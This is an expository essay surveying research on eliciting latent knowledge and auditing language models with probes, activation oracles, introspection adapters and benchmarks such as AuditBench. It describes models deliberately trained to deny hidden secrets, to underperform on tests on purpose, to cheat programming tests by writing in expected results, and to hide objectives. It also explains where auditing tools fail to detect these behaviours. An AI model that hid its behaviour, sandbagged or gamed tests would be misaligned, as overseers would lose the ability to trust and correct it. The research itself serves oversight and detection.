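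Another test requires that the model understand how people use the relevant words, and that it would answer correctly wherever people can judge the answer if doing so lowered its loss. If a model passes this test but still answers a question wrongly, the reason can't merely be that it didn't know what people mean by "diamond".

The remaining three tests concern use:

- The fact matters to the model's task, so the best output would have been very different if the fact had been different.
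- Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and this correlation causes the model to achieve a lower loss.
- On the input in question, the model does much better than it would have done in a world where its wrong answer was right, and the same feature is the reason.

A definition that required only correlation would include Flint's rock, or a recording that the predictor never consults. The causal requirement excludes both. Suppose one of the predictor's features tracks tampering with the camera, and the predictor correctly forecasts a fake picture of the diamond. If that feature had wrongly indicated that the camera was working, the predictor would have forecast an empty pedestal, so the forecast was right because the feature correlated with tampering.

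The factoring example suggests that even this requirement is too weak by itself. A system could store a large product and have the job of judging proposed factors, which it does by division. The stored number is perfectly correlated with the primes, and the system succeeds because of that correlation, but it can't find the primes. Requiring a feature from which the fact is *easy* to read would make the reader's computation part of the definition again.

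Christiano and colleagues' example with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by fixed rules, shows how difficult this reading could become. The predictor tracks individual cells, while people see only the number of living cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. People explain these counts in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. An honest reporter has to identify which pattern of cells makes up each object, then look for that pattern in the predictor's grid. The predictor may represent every cell of an object without having a feature for the object as a whole.

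The description of an object's cell pattern grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the description of its behavior grows more slowly. For large enough objects, a reporter that imitates human reasoning could therefore be simpler than one that translates the predictor's cells into human terms.

### Counterfactuals and action

Christiano's condition for ascribing beliefs to a computation is that the hard work must not be done in making the ascription. This fits the intuition that a system storing the product of two primes doesn't thereby know the primes, since anyone who ascribed that knowledge to it would first have to factor the product. The condition is harder to apply to his example of a program that tests whether numbers are prime. That program counts as knowing that a number is prime if its output would have been different had the number been composite.

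A prime such as 113,327 could not have been composite, and Christiano isn't sure that anybody can make such a counterfactual precise. One could instead test the program on other numbers, but the verdict would depend on which ones. A program that looked only at the last digit could classify both 113,327 and 113,325 correctly. The diamond is an easier case because it could have been somewhere else.

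Flint also considered defining knowledge by what it enables a system to do. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, a later post in his series, compares two computer-driven go-karts entering a right turn. One watches the track with a camera and plans ahead, while the other drives straight until it hits a wall, then corrects its course. At the last moment, somebody freezes the world and replaces the right turn with a left turn. The planner now does worse than if it had approached the left turn normally, because it has partly committed to turning right. The other go-kart does exactly what it would have done on a normal approach.

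This definition measures a system's knowledge of its surroundings by how much such swaps reduce its performance. A recorder that saves all of the wall-bumping go-kart's sensor data doesn't change how the go-kart drives, so the recordings don't count as knowledge. They would count if knowledge were measured by mutual information.

The definition fails for a ship whose crew draws an accurate map of a coastline before the ship sinks. Nobody ever acts on the map, so no swap would affect anyone's performance. But someone who boarded the ship could have seen the map, and it would be strange to deny that it was knowledge just because nobody used it later.

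A commenter replied that the same argument applies to the go-kart's recorder, since somebody could retrieve the recordings and reconstruct the track. The commenter thought the map and the recordings differ in how much computation a reader needs before steering by them. Another commenter suggested defining knowledge relative to a particular agent. Under this definition, a map contains accessible knowledge of the coast to the extent that a navigator can adjust to the coast's shape by looking only at the map. Ten thousand hours of video filmed from ships would contain less accessible knowledge, because the navigator would have to watch it and work out the shape first.

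### Available and used information

Researchers can measure how much of the information in a network's hidden states reaches its answer. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, did this with prompts that assign the word "apple" to one key and "banana" to another. Hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) of filler follow each assignment, and the prompt ends by asking for the first key's value. Let $V$ be the correct word, $H$ the network's hidden state when it has to answer, and $Y$ its preferred word among about 50 candidates. The available information is $I(V;H)$, the used information is $I(V;Y)$, and the routing efficiency is

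$$\eta = \frac{I(V;Y)}{I(V;H)}.$$

Because the network computes $Y$ from $H$, this ratio can't exceed 1.

With 256 tokens of filler, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights preferred the correct candidate in 25.5% of trials. Karim and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict the correct candidate on the trials the model got wrong. The probe was right 2% of the time on the input layer, 8% on a middle layer and 74% on the final layer, compared with about 2% for guessing. Information about the correct word had therefore reached the final layer, where the model needed it to answer, even though the model answered with a different word.

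The probe did worse as the task became harder. With 512 tokens of filler, it found the correct word in 39% of such errors. When the prompt assigned several values to the same key and asked for the first, it succeeded in 35% of errors with 256 tokens and 12% with 512. The models were small and the tasks mostly artificial, and Karim and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism explains failures on ordinary documents.

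The causes of the failures were also tested by copying parts of the computation from runs in which the model was right into runs in which it failed. In three model families, late attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, tended to restore the correct answer. Late layers of the other main type, which process each position separately, tended to corrupt it. Repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised accuracy at 1,024 tokens from 0 out of 400 to 399 out of 400, but inserting these reminders requires knowing the correct assignment.

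The measure of available information is generous because it uses Shannon information. A system that stores only the product of some primes therefore has complete information about those primes available, and its routing efficiency is zero if it answers at random. The finding about language models is convincing because a linear probe can compute very little by itself.

Their measure of used information is strict by comparison, since it counts only the network's preferred word. In another run with 256 tokens, the correct word's score was 1.81 below that of the highest-scoring wrong word, which gives it about a sixth of that word's probability. An overseer who could see all the scores might therefore recover some of the information that the measure counts as unused.

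### When the mapping does the work

Interventions seem to avoid the problem of the reader's work, because the network itself has to act on the changed hidden state. But somebody still has to decide which part of the state to change. Consider a network that receives four items and judges whether

$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4),$$

which holds if both pairs match or neither does. A researcher might suppose that the network first works out whether the left pair matches. To test this, the researcher needs an alignment map $\varphi$, a reversible function that turns the hidden state into new coordinates, some of which supposedly hold the answer about the left pair. The test then has three steps:

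1. Run the network on an input whose left pair matches, and save those coordinates.
2. Run it on an input whose left pair doesn't match, and replace the same coordinates with the saved ones.
3. Convert everything back with $\varphi^{-1}$, and let the network finish.

If the hypothesis is right, the network's answer should flip. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer. A high score is supposed to show that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

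In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that this test becomes trivial if $\varphi$ can be any reversible function. Under their assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. They assume that one could list all possible inputs, that different inputs always lead to different hidden states, and that each layer has some state that leads to each possible output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. They consider these assumptions reasonable for most modern networks.

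The proof works because each input produces a different hidden state, so the hidden state identifies the input. Roughly speaking, a complicated enough $\varphi$ can determine the input, carry out the proposed algorithm without relying on the network to do so, and select a hidden state from which the rest of the network will give the required answer.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on untrained networks with random weights, and accuracy exceeded 80% on the task with two pairs. They then tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm tracks the order of the names. With a non-linear map, untrained models of every size from 31 million to 410 million weights matched the algorithm almost perfectly. The two smallest models can't do the task even after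 full training.

The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The experiments are more troubling because Sutter and colleagues tested the learned maps on examples held out from training. But for an algorithm that copies the first item, accuracy stayed near 50% even with the non-linear map, which they attribute to the map's limited capacity.

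The accuracy of linear maps was more informative. For the 410-million-weight model, it rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. But a linear map can miss facts that a network encodes nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. They link this problem to the older dispute over how powerful a probe should be.

Before training, the 410-million-weight model needed a map with several layers to match the algorithm. Later in training, one or two layers were enough. This suggests that an overseer could compare the complexity of the map the trained network needs with that of the map a copy with random weights needs. A large difference would be better evidence that the network represents a fact than a perfect score with one powerful map.

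### Generous and strict definitions

The sunken map is a good reason to prefer a generous definition. A model might hold the layout of a building's alarms for months before any plan called for it, and an overseer who counted only facts that had already affected the model's behaviour would find out too late. A strict definition based on training loss would also exclude a legible record of the diamond's colour if the colour had never mattered to the task. The difference between tracking a fact and calculating it can also be very small. A system that stores 8,051 and 7,872 and can do arithmetic could find the prime factors of 8,051 in a few steps. It would be odd to say that it learned something about the world by taking those steps.

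But a generous definition is of little use without a limit on how much the reader can compute. Like Shannon information, it gives a SmartVault owner who has the raw sensor data no reason to query the predictor. The owner wants to query it because it may have done work that the owner can't repeat, and a strict definition picks out that work. A strict definition is also fairer for assigning blame. If a model stored only a large product, nobody can reasonably criticise its developers for failing to ask it for the prime factors.

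The cryptographic definition suggests a workable limit, under which a model knows a fact if the fact takes much less computation to obtain with the model than with only the model's inputs. The map, the stored count and the square-root machine pass this test, while the bare product and the go-kart's recordings fail. Passing it doesn't establish that the model used the fact. To claim that a SmartVault chose a plan *because* the camera would show a fake diamond, an investigator needs more evidence, such as an intervention that changes the plan and relies on a map too simple to have worked out the tampering itself.

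## How the overseer's tools change what is accessible

How hard it is to get a fact out of a model depends partly on what the overseer is allowed to do with it. Someone who can only chat with the model has fewer options than someone who can write the first words of its replies, read its hidden states or retrain it. To measure this effect, researchers train a model to have a fact or habit that it doesn't reveal on its own. They then keep the model fixed, give investigators different tools, and count how often each tool leads to the answer. Black-box tools use only the model's input and output text, while white-box tools also use its internals.

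### Secrets that a model uses but denies

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three kinds of secret-keeping model. One gives hints about a secret word but never writes it. Another follows an encoded instruction without revealing it. The third gives answers that fit the user's gender but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers checked that the models used their secrets, for example by asking the first to give hints about any word.

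The investigator was a smaller language model that knew what kind of secret to look for. It usually learned nothing from direct questions, because the models had learned to refuse them. Two black-box tools worked much better. In prefilling, the investigator writes the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and the model continues from there. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, and its training in secrecy may not extend to that role. With these tools, the investigator succeeded over 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. (It had five guesses at the instruction, and a random guess at the gender would be right half the time.)

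The white-box tools included the logit lens, which shows the words the network would predict from a hidden state if it stopped at that layer, and sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into features that people can label. These tools helped less than prefilling. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without computing its secret, so the secret does not appear in the hidden states. On ordinary requests, where the models had to use their secrets, white-box information helped in most cases. A fact may therefore be readable from a model's hidden states on one prompt and not on another.

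When the investigator asked the model directly for the secret word, almost every tool failed to reveal it. But prefilling worked notably better when the investigator asked for the word in another language, because the training had mainly suppressed the English word. An overseer who tried only English would have wrongly concluded that prefilling couldn't reveal the word.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

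*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier contests in which some people planted a behaviour and others looked for it. In one, three of four teams discovered a hidden objective. In the other, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Human teams are hard to recruit and can't repeat a contest once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* uses an AI agent as the investigator.

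The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final predictions was right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
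|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |

Text completion makes the model continue plain text outside the chat format. The investigating agent can use it directly or through a helper, a second language model that writes many different prompts, runs them all and returns the results. Without the helper, the agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The operation is the same with or without the helper, so the 23-point difference comes from how thoroughly the agent used it.

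Honesty steering shifts the model's hidden states in a direction associated with honest answers. It made the agent less successful because the steered models often generated false admissions of faults, which the agent then investigated.

Even accurate evidence didn't always help the agent. One model cheats on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed the agent features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

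How much a tool helped also varied by model. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 15 with helper-assisted prefilling. Average success across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers had trained the models. In the most difficult group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

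### Models that describe hidden states

Another kind of tool is a language model that takes a second model's hidden states as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Researchers introduced this task, called LatentQA, in 2024. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on more varied data so that they could answer questions unlike those in their training.

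An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read, before anyone has planted a secret in that model. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers take a hidden state $v$ from the target model, scale it to the length of the oracle's own state $h$, and add the two:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The oracle then writes its answer as usual. It was trained on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions the target had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the ones whose hidden states it had received. These examples need no human labels.

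On the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. On the encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best such tool scored 52%. The oracle also matched or beat the best black-box tool on two of the three kinds of secret, although its training included no hidden states from fine-tuned models.

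Oracles often guess, however, because nothing in their training teaches them to express uncertainty. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reduced the errors by asking each question ten times and keeping only answers that at least eight of the ten samples agreed on. In their version of the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Of the answers they kept, 94.3% were right, but these covered only 19.4% of the cases. An oracle could still make the same plausible but wrong guess every time.

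### Reading the state or guessing the answer

A decoder of this kind can answer correctly without revealing anything about how the target works. Suppose the target is given a sentence about Japan, and the overseer asks the decoder which currency the country uses. The hidden states may contain enough information for the decoder to reconstruct the word "Japan" and answer from its own training. Because the overseer already has the sentence, they learn nothing about the target from this answer.

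Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this by giving a model the original text and the question but no hidden states. On six sets of factual questions, it averaged 64%, the same as a LatentQA decoder built from the same model. With a second model, the text-only method averaged 68% and the decoder 61%.

They then trained either the target or the decoder, but not both, on facts about invented people. When only the target was trained on these facts, the decoders got none of them right. When only the decoder was trained on them, a faithful decoder should have scored zero, but the LatentQA decoder gave the "right" attribute between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers were probably correct by chance, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but even those attributed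 to the target facts that it didn't have.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with their more broadly trained oracles. The target had learned biographies of made-up people, and its prompt contained only a person's name. Oracles for openly available models gave the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles had never seen the biographies, so some of the information must have come from the target's hidden states.

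Bauer and colleagues tried to use the training data to discourage guessing. They had a language model split the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target's hidden states on that text. This improved the oracle's score more than any other change they made.

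Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an oracle asked whether a model takes the user for a Russian speaker could guess "yes". Their method is less open to this problem because it describes a hidden state without being asked a question about it. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

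The descriptions contain many false details, so they need checking too. The method's second network can reconstruct 60–80% of the variation in the hidden states from the text, but this is only a weak check on any single claim in the text. Interventions provide stronger evidence. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states, and shifted the model's state by the difference between the two. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

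Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a version of the model from the contest that three of four human teams had won. An AI agent with the descriptions could identify the hidden objective without access to the model's training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably allowed. The network that wrote the descriptions had started as a copy of the audited model, so it may have drawn on what it had itself learned about the objective. That possibility weakens any claim that the model was using the objective when it wrote a particular reply, but it isn't a problem for an overseer who wants to know what the model learned in training, because the copy learned it in the same training.

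### Training a model to report its own behaviour

An overseer who can retrain a model can also try to make it describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, giving each a known behaviour. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made each copy describe its behaviour. Finally, they attached the adapter to copies with behaviours it had not been trained to report.

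With this adapter, the *AuditBench* agent succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0% for helper-assisted text completion, so the advantage may be very small. On a model with 52 related habits, 16 came out with the adapter and 2 without it. The model never stated the objective behind them, which was to get high scores from the system that graded its answers.

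In July 2026, Kutsyk and Zieliński, in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, took the opposite approach and trained a separate adapter for each model under investigation. Their method, SAR, needs the model and the data someone used to fine-tune it. It first calculates a behaviour direction

$$v = \text{mean}\big[h(\text{fine-tuning prompts})\big] - \text{mean}\big[h(\text{neutral prompts})\big],$$

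where $h$ is the model's hidden state just before it answers. The adapter then learns to continue 37 general statements about the model's own behaviour, none of which mentions what the behaviour is. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda_A \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda_S \mathcal{L}_{\text{stable}}.$$

The first term keeps the output close to ordinary text. The second pushes the hidden states towards $v$ while the model describes itself. The third helps the model describe the behaviour in coherent English instead of acting it out, for example by answering in French when its hidden habit is to switch to French.

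Kutsyk and Zieliński compared SAR with the introspection adapter on seven models with hidden behaviours and one control. They asked each model 100 general questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five answers described the behaviour. The average success rate was 66% for SAR and 39% for the introspection adapter. SAR described a wrong behaviour in 29% of all answers, against 59% for the introspection adapter, though human raters found a smaller difference. SAR also uses each model's training data, which the introspection adapter doesn't, so the two methods had unequal resources.

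The introspection adapter was also very sensitive to how the target had learned its behaviour. Its success rate on one behaviour, inserting French phrases, fell from 100% to 10% when only the fine-tuning settings changed, while SAR's stayed between 61% and 81%. Neither method reliably identified what triggers a behaviour, so an overseer might learn that a model inserts French phrases without learning when it does so.

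Three of the models had picked up broader habits than their training examples showed. One was trained only to give wrong answers to trivia questions, but it also gave false answers to other kinds of questions under certain instructions. An AI judge classified 420 of its 500 SAR answers as correct descriptions of the broad habit, compared with none from the introspection adapter. But across the three models, human raters agreed with only about 30% of the judge's "broad" classifications. At that rate, they would accept roughly 125 of the 420. Someone who read the wrong trivia answers could also guess fairly easily that the model might say other false things.

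The German-cities model is a harder test of whether self-reports go beyond the training data. It had learned to answer questions about numbers with the former German names of cities, and then began to bring up German nationalism and Nazi-era history, which its training data never mentioned. SAR did worse here, with 13 broad descriptions against 37 for the introspection adapter. Kutsyk and Zieliński attribute the difficulty to the subtraction that defines $v$. This model's hidden states seem to contain a German theme even on neutral prompts. If the theme has strength $b$ on the fine-tuning prompts and $cb$ on the neutral ones, the subtraction leaves only $(1-c)b$. They therefore took the neutral states from the model before fine-tuning, and SAR produced the 13 descriptions with this correction.

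There is still some evidence that SAR's reports reflect what a model has learned and not just its dataset. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained adapters on five versions of the model that switches to French, saved during fine-tuning. Success was at most 8% for the versions that had barely learned to switch, and above 50% for those that had mostly or fully learned to.

### Dates, tools and planted facts

A verdict that a fact is inaccessible should therefore state its date and the tools used. Between October and December 2025, activation oracles raised the best white-box success rate on the secret word about fivefold. In the original contest, ten detection methods had failed on the models that deliberately underperformed. In April 2026, the introspection adapter led these models to report this kind of behaviour in 33.0% of their answers, against 15.8% for comparable models without the behaviour. This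 is a useful warning sign, though it didn't reveal exactly what the models were doing.

The list should also include which prompts the investigator tried, how much help it had in using the tools, and who had access. Cywiński and colleagues noted in 2025 that outside auditors generally had only black-box access to models before release. A fact that could be found only with hidden states or retraining could then be accessible to a developer but not to its auditor.

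All these success rates come from planted facts, which may be easier to find than those a model picks up in ordinary training. Narrow fine-tuning can leave conspicuous traces in the hidden states. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their models without mixing in unrelated conversations, and white-box tools looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter brought out two behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when they added the behaviours after training the adapter, but in only 8% and 10% when the model they used to build the adapter's training set already had the behaviours.

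Planted facts are in one respect harder to find than facts learned in ordinary training, because researchers train the models to deny them. A model may readily reveal a fact it learned in ordinary training if someone asks the right question. But the investigators in these experiments know there is something to find, and sometimes what kind of thing it is, whereas an overseer of an ordinary model may not know what to ask about.

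## The definitions applied to the same cases

Comparing the criteria means holding the overseer fixed, because most verdicts change with skill, time and tools. Let the overseer be a team of skilled people who have a day for each question, can correctly label whatever they can check in that time, and can read the model's hidden states. For this team, a fact is

- verifiable if the team can confirm a claimed answer with little risk of accepting a false one;
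- trainable if a feasible training run on the team's labels gives a reporter that is right across the whole class of such questions;
- derivable if a very large organisation of such people would work it out from the same observations, without looking inside the model;
- decodable if a linear probe trained on the team's labels can read it from the hidden states;
- represented if some feature of the model's own computation tracks it.

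In the last three rows of the table, the model has correctly worked out what happened.

| Fact | Verifiable | Trainable | Derivable | Decodable | Represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Alice is thinking but not saying | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| Roughly how much rain will fall next year | Not yet | Probably | Probably | No | No |
| Where a long path ends, if the model could trace it but hasn't | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
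| Whether a conclusion follows, if a probe can read this but the model never states it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A fact that only a large decoder reads | Varies | Probably | Varies | No | Unclear |
| That some code will be hard to maintain, if the only support is a good track record | Not yet | Probably | Unclear | Probably | As an estimate |
| That somebody secretly swapped a chair for an identical one | No | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes |
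| That "miasma" caused an outbreak of flu | In part | Probably | Unclear | Probably | Not as miasma |
| That undetectable machines in Bob's neurons made him pick a number | No | No | No | No | Yes |

### Thoughts, forecasts and unfinished calculations

Most of the verdicts on Alice are unclear because the team can label her thoughts only when she reveals them, and a reporter or probe trained on those labels might learn what she would say she is thinking rather than what she is thinking. A good predictor of her speech probably represents her thoughts, but the labels don't determine whether training will find that representation.

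The rain forecast is different because it can be verified just by waiting. A weather model that predicts six hours at a time needs 1,460 steps to cover a year, and none of its features represents the year's total rainfall until it has taken them all. A model trained on short steps may still give a roughly correct total, since some such models reproduce long-run averages well.

The path comes from *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, which described an ant's moves on a grid to language models and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. Guessing scores 0.5. A probe scored 0.70 on short paths and 0.58 on paths too long for a model to follow without writing anything down. Anybody can get the answer for the long paths by adding up the moves, and a model trained to write down the ant's position after each move could presumably do the same. Only looking inside the model fails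 on the long paths, because the model hasn't yet done the calculation.

### The model that always answers "yes"

The fourth row describes the small model from the same experiments, which always answers "yes" when asked whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Yet this is the only row where all five criteria roughly agree that the fact is accessible.

A person with some training in logic can check the conclusion, and a linear probe can detect whether it follows, even for argument structures the probe wasn't trained on. The model needs almost no training to judge this more accurately. Changing how strongly it must lean towards "yes" for its answer to count as a yes raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting this threshold at the median worked equally well, and requires no labels if half of the conclusions are valid. Four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 82%.

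Silence is therefore poor evidence that a fact is inaccessible. But if the arguments were too hard for the team, the conclusion would no longer be verifiable, and the probe's labels would have to come from easier arguments.

### A large decoder's answers

A large decoder is a trained reporter, so a fact counts as trainable if the decoder gets such facts right across a whole class of questions. This doesn't establish that the target model represents the fact. Li and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the target's input from its hidden states. A language model that saw only the reconstructed text then answered questions about as well as the decoder on most of their question sets. In those cases, the decoder may also have been recovering the input text and working out the answers from it.

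They also trained a target on invented people whose names had misleading associations. The output of a decoder that read this target's hidden states matched the stereotypes better than it matched what the target had learned.

Decoders that write free descriptions have a related problem. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four published decoders of the kind that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced. From the descriptions alone, another language model could pick the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. But the text didn't support more than three quarters of the descriptions' individual claims, and some contradicted it. For a sentence that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description offered three other names. In the versions that Lek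 and colleagues trained themselves, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the descriptions became better at reconstructing the hidden states. (A claim that the text doesn't support could still be true of the model's computation, which this test doesn't measure.)

Decoders can also fail to report information that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the hidden states from whether the oracle can put it into words. Whether a large decoder reports a fact is therefore weak evidence of whether the target represents it.

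### Hunches with a good record

Experienced programmers often sense that some code will be hard to maintain, but have little evidence beyond the fact that such hunches have usually been right. If a model makes a similar prediction, the team can check its past accuracy now but must wait to see whether the new prediction is right. Developers can train such a model on old projects whose history is known. It is unclear whether an organisation of people could reach the same judgement by explicit reasoning, since there may be no chain of subquestions that leads to it.

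The model represents its own estimate, but it may not represent whether the estimate is correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that hidden states predicted whether a model would refuse or make something up 7.4 percentage points better than the words of the prompt did, but added almost nothing to predictions of whether the model would be right. A probe could therefore read the estimate reliably and still give the team little idea of when to trust it.

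### Chairs, miasma and machines in the brain

The last three rows adapt what Christiano and colleagues call border cases, in which the correct answer is unclear. They think research should mostly look for unambiguous failures, but they use these cases to explain what they want from a reporter.

In one version of the ship of Theseus, an AI describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, while its overseers think in terms of solid objects. If somebody asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago, the AI should say yes. Its description may contain no single object that stays the same, but people explain why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05 by saying that it is the same chair.

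Now suppose that somebody replaced the chair with a lookalike, or replaced it bit by bit within that minute. People may disagree about whether a chair replaced bit by bit is still the same chair. But it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it, when somebody chose the replacement parts to match. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues don't much mind whether the AI calls the old ship the same ship, provided its answers distinguish between the possible reasons the ship still looks the same. The question in the table is therefore about the swap, which has a definite answer, rather than about identity, which may not.

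In the miasma case, the AI knows about viruses but its overseers blame bad air. Christiano and colleagues want the AI to report miasma after a flu outbreak, because something real produces the pattern that the overseers call miasma. They want it to report no miasma if a poisoner caused the illness, because a poisoner would produce the same pattern only by coincidence.

The overseers can verify the pattern but not its cause. A probe trained on their labels would probably find the feature the model uses to represent contagious illness, and nobody needs to decide whether that feature "is" miasma unless a case like the poisoning comes up. Christiano and colleagues consider the right answer here a philosophical question, and they don't require the AI to explain germs.

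In their third case, tiny machines influence a person's neurons in ways that look random. Alice asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because a machine altered the electrical field in one neuron. People don't expect an explanation for such a choice beyond chance, so Christiano and colleagues accept "randomness" as an answer. They treat the machines like any other detail of brain chemistry that people don't understand.

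However, if Alice asks for the capital of France, people do have an explanation for why Bob says "Paris": he learned it and is willing to say so. If a machine had taken over that part of his brain, worked out the answer and made him say it, it would be unambiguously wrong to report that he answered from what he learned at school. The same technology can therefore be outside the scope of one question but determine the correct answer to another.

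### Narrow and ambitious questions

These verdicts follow from a distinction between narrow and ambitious elicitation. Narrow elicitation covers questions that are "already meaningful to the human" and that someone who understood what was happening could answer unambiguously. Ambitious elicitation would also cover unclear definitions, unfamiliar concepts, and questions such as whether something the person wouldn't approve of is influencing their decisions. The five criteria all assume that the question has a definite answer, which is guaranteed only for narrow questions.

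Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance narrow answers are enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions to their future selves. In their sketch, a person asks narrow questions about the next day in various possible futures and picks the future self whose judgement they most trust. That future self does the same, and so on, until someone much wiser is judging the long-term results.

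Relying on narrow elicitation leaves a gap, as an example about advertising shows. A brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips designs a ten-second advert, and five years later one of its viewers decides to devote their life to making paperclips. The viewer would never have noticed anything wrong, and narrow elicitation isn't meant to reveal the advert's influence.

Christiano and colleagues tentatively propose comparing this future with others that looked just as good to the viewer beforehand, but in which the viewer saw a different advert. If almost none of those viewers care about paperclips, the odd result deserves little weight. This remedy requires the AI to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, which they say may remain an open problem even if somebody solves narrow elicitation.

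### Which criteria imply which

A verifiable fact can fail all four of the other criteria. Suppose a model has an encrypted archive but has never seen the 256-bit key. Anyone can test a proposed key by trying to open the archive. But no feasible training run would find the key, no organisation could search through about $10^{77}$ possibilities, and the model's hidden states don't contain the key.

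A fact can be trainable without being verifiable. For example, Wen and colleagues tested a model on blog posts, and it identified the writer's gender more accurately than people did. If a new post is anonymous and nobody can trace the writer, the model's answer will usually be correct, but nobody can confirm it.

The facts a model learns in training don't have to be derivable by human reasoning, at least not with a reasonable amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold with a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the explaining model would take far more computation to train. People who relied on explanations would then fall behind people who trained networks only to predict. This doesn't prove that any fact is beyond human reasoning, and Christiano and colleagues accept that somebody might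 yet show that groups of people doing science can learn anything that training can.

For yes-or-no questions, decodable facts are also trainable, because a probe trained on the team's labels that reads a fact correctly across a class of questions is already a reporter. This argument doesn't extend to open questions, where a probe can recognise the right answer without being able to produce it. *Inside-Out* estimates that using a probe to choose answers could improve accuracy by a further 40% in relative terms, but only if the models produced correct answers that they almost never give. Trainable facts aren't always decodable. In the ant's path case, a model could learn to trace the path even though its hidden states contain almost no sign of where the path ends.

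A probe can sometimes decode a fact from a model's hidden states even though the model doesn't represent that fact. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. For two of the three models they tested, probes on another model's hidden states did about as well as probes on the model's own. Gemma's hidden states can therefore help to predict Qwen's mistakes, although Gemma presumably has no feature that tracks Qwen. The probe can rely on how hard the question is and on the agreement between the models, which were right or wrong together on about 75–80% of questions.

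Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but none on mathematics. So a small part of the signal about facts seems to be private to the model.

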